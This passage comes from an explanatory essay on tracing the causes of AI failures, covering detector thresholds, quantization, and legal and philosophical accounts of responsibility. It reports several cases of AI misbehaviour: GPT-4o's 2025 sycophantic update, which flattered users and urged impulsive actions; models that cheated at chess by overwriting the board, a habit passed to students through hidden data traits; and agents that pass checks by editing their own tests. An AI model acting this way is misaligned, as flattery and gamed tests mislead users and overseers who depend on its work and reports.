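where the $C$ terms are the harms of false braking and of a missed pedestrian. On that reading, a cut-off of 0.448 treats false braking as about 0.8 times as bad as missing a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers made no such calculation, and a detector's scores need not be true probabilities. But anyone who defends the cut-off has to defend some view of the two harms.

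Which error developers consider worse depends on who else can act. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the developer of an autonomous vehicle may accept many false detections to miss fewer pedestrians. SMIRK's developers gave more weight to avoiding false detections, partly because they could count on a driver as backup. If a company put the same detector into a driverless car, that reason would no longer apply, but the 0.448 threshold might well stay in the code.

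The same cut-off can also miss a much larger share of one group than of another. In the invented model, if children's scores were lower by 1 on the log-odds scale, the detector would miss 32% of them at a cut-off of 0.448. If few of the test images showed children, these misses would barely raise the overall miss rate.

### After release

People continue to shape a system's behaviour once it is in use. Martens and colleagues note that AI systems usually add rules around the model, such as guard rails and lists of what to block or allow. In the cost case, the hospital had a second, lower cut-off at the 55th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above it. Another hospital could use the same model with different cut-offs and help different patients.

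The doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias when choosing whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from among those with similar scores. This difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk, the share would have been 26.9%.

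A hospital that uses a language model can change the model's answers by editing a few lines of instructions, without changing its parameters. People may also change how they behave around a system. Drivers who trust automatic braking may watch the road less closely, which makes it more dangerous when the detector misses a pedestrian, even though the detector is the same. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can add to this over-reliance, for example by leading a doctor to follow bad advice. An investigator therefore needs to know which model was running, its settings and instructions, and what the people involved were doing at the time.

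### Why the choices are hard to recover

Many choices leave no record. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labelling data for automated driving. One machine-learning expert at a carmaker said that teams labelling their own data may pass on details in meetings, and that people easily forget them. Another interviewee said that some datasets lack information about how the annotators made the labels.

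Even a written instruction may change as it passes between organisations. According to one researcher, carmakers' requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. The researcher also said that guidelines had not clearly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. It was unclear, for instance, whether someone on a scooter counted. If a detector later missed a scooter rider, the carmaker's requirement might look sound even though the error came from an annotator's guess.

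These interviews show that people in the industry recognise such problems, but not how often the problems occur or how many failures they cause. The experts also described errors in general terms, without tracing particular crashes to them.

Some choices are defaults that nobody consciously made for the system in question, such as the absence of girls from SMIRK's catalogue of child figures. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees had used a US list of object types that did not include trams. In the pneumonia records, the heart rate is zero for 91% of patients, apparently because whoever compiled the data used zero for any normal or unmeasured rate. The records contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found this out only because the model's curve for heart rate looked odd, and a neural network could have learned from the same zeros without anyone noticing.

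Outsiders rarely have enough access to a model to find such choices. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cost label because they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs, the quantity it was trained to predict and the patients' later health. They describe this access as unusual, since companies normally keep such algorithms secret.

Labelling software can make even a complete record misleading. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators trusted automatic labels too much and accepted them with little checking. A program's decision might then be recorded as a person's.

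## How do automated tools change what a model does?

A carmaker could keep SMIRK's training images, cut-off and parameters unchanged, and the detector in its car could still give different scores from the one the developers tested. To compute a score, the carmaker needs a program that converts the parameters for the car's chip, a compiler that turns the calculation into instructions, and software that runs them. Each can change the result. Other tools affect a model earlier, by producing the data it learns from.

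### The order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. It rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010$$

Real computers keep more digits, so the errors are smaller, but a network adds up a huge number of products. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

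Thinking Machines showed that an unpredictable order of additions is mostly not why language models answer the same question differently each time. Engineers had often blamed it because the many parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results matched to the last digit.

The real source was the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split long sums differently depending on the batch's size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

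Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Language models normally choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. Thinking Machines switched this randomness off, so the model always took the most probable token. It still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed which token was most probable, and each later token depended on the ones before it.

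Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that this approach requires engineers to write new kernels and slows down every request, including those that don't need to be repeatable.

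SMIRK's detector processes one image at a time, so its batch size never changes. But the batch size can change when a hospital sends patient records to a language model on a shared server. An investigator who resubmits a record after a harmful recommendation could then get different advice from the same model. Fixed-order kernels would make the advice reproducible, but not more accurate.

### Converting a model to smaller numbers

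Developers usually train a network with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, but small computers in cars and drones often run it with 8-bit integers, which take less memory and can be faster to process. A conversion program picks a scale $s$ for each group of numbers and replaces each number $x$ with an integer $q$:

$$q = \text{round}(x/s), \quad -128 \le q \le 127, \qquad x \approx s\,q$$

With a scale of 0.1, the number 3.14 becomes 31, which stands for 3.1. A scale of 0.05 is more precise and gives 3.15, but the largest number the format can hold is then 6.35, so a 9 becomes 6.35. The program generally chooses the scale by running some sample images through the network and measuring the range of values.

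In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, Karjol and Hanna (2026) measured how conversion to 8-bit form affects detectors trained on 70,000 driving images. They used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. After conversion, a large detector's score fell from 0.595 to 0.456, and the share of objects it found fell from 55% to about 42%. A detector a quarter of the size fell only from 0.533 to 0.502. A manufacturer that picked the higher-scoring detector before conversion would therefore have ended up with the worse one afterwards. These figures cover every type of object in the images, including cars, and the tests ran on an Nvidia graphics card instead of car hardware, so the loss for pedestrians in a real car may differ.

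The settings of the conversion program can matter even more. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a detector that finds people in aerial video. The 8-bit version scored 0.694 with one method of choosing the scales, almost the same as the original's 0.702. The software library's default method nearly halved the score, to 0.361, with the same parameters and no error message.

Even a correctly converted model can behave differently on different chips. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one converted image classifier on several processors and compared their answers on 1,000 images. Processors using the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000, but those using different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965, even with the same file and scales. The unconverted model gave the same answers on every pair of processors on which Shin tested it.

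The differences arise when each chip multiplies the sum by the scale and rounds it. The sums themselves are exact, because integers can be added in any order without changing the total, so this is the reverse of what one might expect. The changed answers were improvements about as often as mistakes, so overall accuracy barely changed. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for car computers, requires converted models to keep 99% or 99.9% of the original's accuracy on its safety-related tasks. A model could pass that test and still give a different answer from the original on one image in 25. Cars that run a model on two different chips as a cross-check may also get different answers from them when neither chip is faulty.

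Shin also found a much larger failure, in which a Qualcomm accelerator ignored the scales in the file. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005, but the program still compiled and ran normally. Another maker's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is far safer. Shin tested only one unit of each device, so the results can't show how common such failures are.

In the case of the missed child, an investigator could check the converter by running the camera image through both the original network and the version in the car. If the original gave 0.46 and the car's version 0.41, the conversion made the difference between braking and not braking. No saliency map or study of the training images would have revealed that. The test takes little work, but it requires the manufacturer to have kept both versions.

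### Three faults at once

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual, although nobody had changed the models' parameters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the software that runs the models.

| Fault | Began | What it did | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
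| Output corruption | 25 August | Made wildly unsuitable tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 2 September |
| Compiler | 26 August | Sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

The routing fault first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. After one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

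The compiler fault dated back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed the symptom and added a workaround. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some of the operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that should have picked the same most probable token could then pick different ones, and that token sometimes disappeared.

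In August 2025 they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model set-ups, the shortcut could give an entirely wrong answer. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so an engineer who turned on those tools to look for it could make it disappear.

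The overlap made all three faults harder to find. Each produced different symptoms, at different rates and on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect the increase with that day's server change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the test question right. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed more sensitive ones and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users, because a test on a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing fault.

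This is the company's own account, but its detail makes it unusually useful. It also shows the limits of even a determined investigation. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so nobody knows for certain whether the bug affected that model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, can pass on useful behaviour. Karjol and Hanna trained a second small detector on both the correct labels and the large detector's scores. After conversion to 8 bits, 75% of its detections were correct, compared with 65% for the small detector trained on labels alone.

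In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can also pass on traits that a reader would never find in the data. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
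2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

The student often names cats more frequently than before. In the original experiments, preferences passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

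*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely mechanism. The instruction about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. The same direction has a different effect in a different model, which would explain why traits pass best between copies of the same model.

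Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the general instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% without any general instructions, compared with 9% before training.

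In a preliminary forum post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) produced the effect with every size of LoRA addition and when training all the parameters. This required a suitable learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and, in some cases, up to a million examples instead of 10,000. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found it when training all the parameters of a small model. Calling the effect an artefact therefore seems too strong, although it is clearly sensitive to how developers train the student.

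Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs, so a shared model is not strictly necessary, but this transfer was usually much smaller. Among copies of one small model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the typical gain in those cases was 35 percentage points. Among models that differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 percentage points.

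*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that skills and bad habits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. A student trained on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher skilled at counting letters improved at that task from 27% correct to 44%, and to 60% in a second set-up. In another test, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

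The effect can reach images too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number sequences to train student models that handle both text and pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's topic, whether an animal, a colour or a pattern. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between pictures of the topic and other pictures. A shift that small would not necessarily make a model misidentify anything, and none of these experiments involved a pedestrian detector.

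They weaken a common safeguard, inspecting data before training on it. A reviewer could read every number in these datasets and find nothing wrong. To know what a student model might have picked up, a developer also has to know which model produced the data and what instructions that model was given.

### Qualifying a tool

Aviation has dealt with unreliable tools for decades through tool qualification, which means collecting evidence that a tool works well enough for how much developers rely on it. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets five qualification levels, ranging from the strictest, for tools that could insert an error into the most critical flight software (such as code generators), to the lightest, for tools that could only fail to detect an error (such as test checkers).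 At either level, the developer states what the tool must do and gathers evidence that a particular version does it.

Developers don't usually qualify compilers, because they test the compiled program instead. But that testing can miss compiler bugs. The compiler bug at Anthropic appeared and disappeared depending on seemingly unrelated conditions, and the company's evaluations did not catch the damage.

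In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA takes a similar position on AI-based tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is policy, not a binding rule, and the paper doesn't define full verification.

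Fully verifying a conversion program could mean comparing the original and converted models image by image on the car's own chip, since an average can hide the changes that Shin found. Full verification is harder to define for data that a model produced. Even if every label is correct, the kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues discovered could still occur, so a manufacturer would also have to test the model trained on that data.

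### When AI agents build the pipeline

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. One agent might write SMIRK's labelling script, choose the conversion settings and write the tests. Small research projects on subliminal learning already use AI at several stages. Tang and colleagues used one model to write training documents and disclose that AI tools helped with the code and gave feedback on the experimental design, but they don't say how much of this work the tools did. Feng had Claude judge whether each trained model still wrote coherently and set aside those that did not.

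Qualifying such an agent in the traditional way would be very difficult because it accepts almost any request, whereas a code generator has a narrow job and a fixed version. The agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on the software that serves it. If a manufacturer had tested a Claude-based agent in July 2025, the results would not have covered the faults that began in August, although the model was the same. Running a fixed copy with fixed-order kernels would make the agent repeatable, and evidence about it would stay relevant for longer. But its behaviour on a few hundred test tasks would still be weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual one.

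Verifying what the agent produces is more realistic, at least for ordinary code. If an agent wrote the rule that the car brakes below four seconds, an engineer could trace that line to its requirement and test it as if a person had written it. But the checks have to be independent. An agent that can edit its own tests could pass them without doing the work, much as the chess-playing models overwrote the board. A second copy of the same model may not be a reliable reviewer either, because it may miss the same errors.

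Settings are harder to verify than code. If an agent had kept the default method in *Moving Like a Human*, its script would have had no bug, and a reviewer who read only the script would probably have approved it. After an accident, an investigator might find the line that halved the detector's accuracy but not find anyone who had decided to put it there.

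## When people, data and tools act together, what is the cause?

After a crash, an investigator might find a doubtful decision, a gap in the training data and a damaging conversion, all in the same car. There is often no definite amount that each contributed to the crash, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose a company adapts SMIRK's detector for use at dusk and tests a version that misses 1% of pedestrians. Three things change before the car goes on sale:

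- **H, a human decision:** a safety team raises the cut-off from 0.448 to 0.50 to reduce ghost braking.
- **D, a gap in the data:** a supplier retrains the detector on new images that include few people in dark clothes.
- **T, a tool:** engineers convert the network to 8-bit numbers for the car's chip.

The table gives an invented miss rate for every combination.

| Changes in the car | Miss rate at dusk |
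|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| H | 2% |
| D | 4% |
| T | 1% |
| H and D | 10% |
| H and T | 3% |
| D and T | 6% |
| H, D and T | 30% |

The car on the road has all three changes, so it misses 30% of pedestrians, 29 percentage points more than the version the company tested.

### Dividing up the 29 points

One way to measure the effect of a change is to make it alone. Measured this way, H adds 1 point, D adds 3 and T adds nothing. These add up to 4 points, which leaves 25 unexplained.

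Another way is to start with the finished car and undo one change at a time. Undoing H lowers the miss rate by 24 points, from 30% to 6%. Undoing D lowers it by 27 points, and undoing T lowers it by 20. These effects add up to 71 points, more than twice the increase they are supposed to explain.

Both sets of measurements are correct. They disagree because the changes interact, which means that the effect of each depends on whether the others are present. The 29 points break down as follows:

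$$29 = \underbrace{1+3+0}_{\text{each alone}} + \underbrace{5+1+2}_{\text{extra from pairs}} + \underbrace{17}_{\text{extra from all three}}$$

For example, H and D together add 9 points, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The last 17 points appear only in a car with all three changes.

Shapley's formula, which averages the effect of each change over every order of making them, gives H about 9.7 points, D 12.2 and T 7.2. The formula makes these shares sum to the total (29, apart from rounding) whatever the miss rates are, so the sum is not evidence that they are the true shares. It splits the 17 points equally among the three changes, and nothing in the table supports an equal split over any other.

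The shares also depend on the scale used to measure the increase. The miss rate rose by 29 points, which is also a thirtyfold rise. An analyst could divide up the thirtyfold rise instead, by applying the formula to the logarithm of the miss rate. T's share would then fall from 25% to 15% and D's would rise from 42% to 53%, although the car is the same.

The simpler measurements do answer some practical questions. A company that can make only one repair should fix the data, because that brings the miss rate down to 3%. Engineers who tested conversion on the original detector were right that it added no misses, but they could not have predicted from this that it would raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points in the finished car.

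### Bricks and mortar

This problem also arises in genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argued that nobody can assign amounts to the causes of a single event if those causes interact. If two men each lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, the volumes of mortar and brick don't measure who contributed more. Lewontin thought it equally senseless to split a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment.

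Researchers had tried to avoid the difficulty by studying differences within a population. They asked how much of the variation in height was associated with variation in genes, rather than dividing up one person's height. Lewontin objected that the answer describes only the population they studied.

The same thing would happen with a fleet of cars. Suppose 90% of the cars have neither D nor T and the other 10% have both. Raising the cut-off across the fleet then adds an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.3 points to the miss rate. If the proportions are reversed, it adds 21.7 points. An analyst could conclude one year that the cut-off hardly matters and the next that it matters enormously, even though the cut-off works the same way in every car.

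Lewontin argued that geneticists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The eight miss rates are a table of this kind. They give the average miss rate for every combination of the three changes, and any set of shares is only a summary of them. An investigator would therefore do better to fill in the table than to argue about shares. This takes eight versions of the detector for three changes but 1,024 for ten, so in a real pipeline most of the table will stay empty.

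Northcott, a philosopher who extends Lewontin's critique, agrees that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of causes, but proposes a replacement. Lewontin did not object to deciding between alternative causes. For example, if either the radar or the detector failed, but not both, investigators can use evidence to determine which.

### One missed pedestrian

Miss rates describe thousands of encounters, while a court has to consider one. Suppose the car fails to detect a jogger and, on another evening, a woman with an umbrella. The investigator runs both images through four versions of the detector and gets these invented scores:

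| Version of the detector | Jogger | Woman with umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| With T | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| With D | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| With D and T | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The car has both D and T, and its cut-off is 0.50, so it misses both people. Undoing any one of the three changes would have let the car detect the jogger, but not the woman. With the old cut-off of 0.448, her score of 0.39 is still too low, and with the old training data it rises only to 0.47, still below 0.50.

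By a common test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. On that test, H, D and T each caused the car to fail to detect the jogger, but none of them caused it to fail to detect the woman. The second conclusion can't be right, because the original detector with the original cut-off would have detected her.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie had a better account. When experts blame a house fire on a short circuit, they mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. The short circuit wasn't enough by itself, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby, and other fires can start without one. For the jogger, the set contains H, D and T, along with the dusk and his dark clothes. For the woman there are two such sets, one with H and one with D, and T isn't an indispensable part of either. On the simplest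 reading of Mackie's account, H and D are therefore both causes of her being missed. But so is the dusk, and his account has no way to pick out the causes a manufacturer could have done something about.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a more formal definition that he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Here one equation is enough:

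$$M = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(D,T) \le c(H)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$M$ is 1 if the car misses the pedestrian, $s$ is the score from the table and $c$ is the cut-off. In simplified form, a factor is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some setting of the other variables in which changing the factor would change the outcome. With the factor left as it was, that setting must still produce the outcome, even if the variables on the path between them return to their actual values.
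3. The factor includes nothing superfluous.

If the supplier had used the old training images, the woman's score would have been 0.47, so the car would have detected her with the old cut-off but missed her with the new one. The change of cut-off (H) is therefore a cause of the miss, and by the same reasoning so is the change of training images (D). The conversion (T) is not a cause, because under every combination of the other two changes, the car's detection of her doesn't depend on it.

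Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a measure of degree. If $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on a factor, then the factor's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. For the woman, H and D score 1/2 each and T scores 0. For the jogger, all three score 1. These scores measure how close each factor came to being decisive, which is useful to know. They aren't shares, since the jogger's add up to 3, so they wouldn't help a judge divide a bill.

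The verdicts also depend on how the analyst sets up the equations. Suppose the analyst lets the cut-off take any value instead of just 0.448 or 0.50. At a cut-off of 0.395, the car would have detected the woman before conversion, when her score was 0.40, but not afterwards, when it was 0.39. T then becomes a cause with a responsibility of 1/2, although nobody proposed that cut-off. Halpern describes a refinement that considers what is normal or typical. It might exclude such a case, but someone would have to decide what counts as normal.

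Leaving out a step can also change what counts as a cause. Suppose mud on the radar stops it from registering the woman, so the car never runs the detector, which would have missed her anyway. If the equations include the step in which the radar triggers the detector, only the mud is a cause. If they omit that step, so that the car simply fails to brake when either part is faulty, the detector is also a cause. Chockler and Halpern give an example with the same structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and only one rock arrives in time to break it.

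Halpern sees this dependence as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model best represents the world. That seems fair, and better than arguing about an undefined word. But in a lawsuit each side can hire an expert with a different model, and the definition of a cause won't show which model is better.

### Changes that passed their tests separately

Something like the invented example may have happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

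OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. The update it discusses included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

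During training, reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

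Three days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two accounts are compatible, but a reader of the earlier one might think that removing the new feedback signal would have solved the problem, whereas the later one gives reason to test the combinations.

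OpenAI's account does not include such a test. The company could have trained eight models, one for each combination of the three changes it names, and measured the flattery in each. Without those results, interaction is a plausible but unestablished explanation. It's possible that the feedback signal alone would have caused most of the flattery and that the earlier tests didn't measure it.

OpenAI did not need to know the cause to make repairs. It first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and reported that this reduced much of the harm. It then restored the previous version of the model, which undid every change at once. The prompt edit helped even though nobody had blamed the old prompt, so a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify a cause.

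### Why this car and not that one?

People seldom want a complete division of causes. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else. To answer, we look for a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case we are comparing it with. The computer scientist Tim Miller later brought this idea to AI in a review of research on how people explain things. McDermid and colleagues also cite the finding that people prefer contrastive explanations, accompanied by an underlying causal one.

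A contrastive question can have a definite answer even when causes interact. Suppose the company also runs a test car that has H and D but still uses the unconverted network, and this car detects the jogger. The conversion fully explains why the car on sale missed him when the test car didn't. H and D matter just as much to the outcome, but both cars have them, so they can't explain the difference. Engineers reason this way whenever they compare a faulty release with the one before it, and this method works very well when only one thing has changed.

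It works less well for assigning blame, because the answer depends on the comparison. A car with the old cut-off also detects the jogger, so compared with that car the explanation is H, but compared with a car trained on the old images it is D. All three answers are true, and in each one a single change accounts for the whole difference. In a dispute, the detector's supplier would presumably choose the comparison that puts the blame on the cut-off, and the carmaker would choose the one that puts it on the supplier's data.

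Comparing each release with the previous one has a similar problem. If the company makes the changes in the order H, D, T, the miss rate rises by 1, 8 and then 20 points. In the order T, H, D, it rises by 0, 2 and then 27 points. In both cases, the team that happens to go last gets most of the blame for a weakness that the earlier changes helped create.

The car that missed the woman with the umbrella is harder still to explain, because every car that differs from it by only one change also misses her. The investigator has to compare it with a car that lacks both H and D, and can then attribute the miss only to the two changes together, with no way to divide it between them. The most natural comparison for a regulator, between the car on the road and the version the company tested, has the same limitation.

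A rule can sometimes settle which comparison to use. If an authority approved the car with a cut-off of 0.448 and the company raised it without permission, it makes sense to compare the car with one that kept the approved setting. But that choice relies on a judgement about what the company ought to have done. The contrastive reply is right that definite answers exist, and one of them may be all that an engineer with a particular repair in mind needs, but it doesn't show that one of them is *the* cause.

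### Many hands

The people responsible for H, D and T could each defend themselves truthfully. The safety team could say that its change by itself added one point to the miss rate, and the conversion engineers could say that theirs added none. A prosecutor could reply, also truthfully, that undoing any one of the changes would have prevented at least 20 of the 29 extra points.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He argued for holding individuals responsible if they contributed to the outcome and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance, rather than simply blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing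 in the 1990s, when teams and companies were already building software from one another's parts.

In the jogger's case, all three groups contributed, so by Thompson's test much depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame takes this knowledge into account. It is roughly the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected an action to have, given what the person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

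Suppose the conversion engineers thought there was a 10% chance that the finished car would also have H and D. Their blame for the missed jogger would be 0.1, although their responsibility was 1. If the safety team had sent them a notice about the new cut-off and they had ignored it, their blame should be higher, because legal blame often depends on what people should have known. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so 0.1 isn't a moral judgement. The example still shows how an organisation that keeps its teams poorly informed about one another's work can produce a serious failure for which nobody in it deserves much blame.

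McDermid and colleagues are right that the justification for a model leads back to people. This is less satisfying when many people were involved, because even a complete record of who decided what may lead to several people who each made a reasonable choice.

### Failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that looking for a chain of causes is often the wrong approach. In her accident model, STAMP, safety is a control problem. People, software and organisations at different levels are supposed to enforce a system's safety constraints. Each controller needs the authority to act, feedback about what is happening and a reasonably accurate picture of the process it controls. An accident means this control was inadequate, even if every component met its specification.

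In the invented example, the constraint might be that the detector must not miss more than 2% of pedestrians at dusk. The safety team chose the new cut-off using scores from the old detector, so its understanding of the system was out of date. The conversion engineers tested the 8-bit network with the old training data. Nobody measured the miss rate of the finished car, and nobody was responsible for stopping its release if the rate was too high. An investigator can establish this without dividing up the 29 points. The remedy is to test the exact version that will go on sale and give someone the power to block its release.

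The OpenAI case fits this model well. The company's published principles already discouraged flattery, but none of its pre-release checks specifically measured it. OpenAI did test the combined model, and the results generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. Several of its planned remedies concern control, such as testing for flattery before release and letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

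One weakness of Leveson's approach is that, with hindsight, an investigator can describe almost any accident as a missing control, because some further test would nearly always have prevented it. The missing test is then one of many causes, and the investigator needs a reason to call it the important one, such as a standard that required it or an obvious way to carry it out. The approach also can't explain why the jogger's score was 0.47. It is better suited to preventing the next accident than to explaining a single output or deciding who should pay.

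### How the law avoids the question

Courts have to decide what caused a harm even when philosophers and engineers disagree. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revises the EU rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, so the reasons for raising the cut-off matter much less than in a claim based on fault.

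The directive then lets courts presume some of what the claimant would find hard to prove:

| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect |
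| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's recitals, as published by the Council of the European Union, list machine learning as a source of technical complexity. Under them, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works or how its characteristics make the causal link harder to prove.

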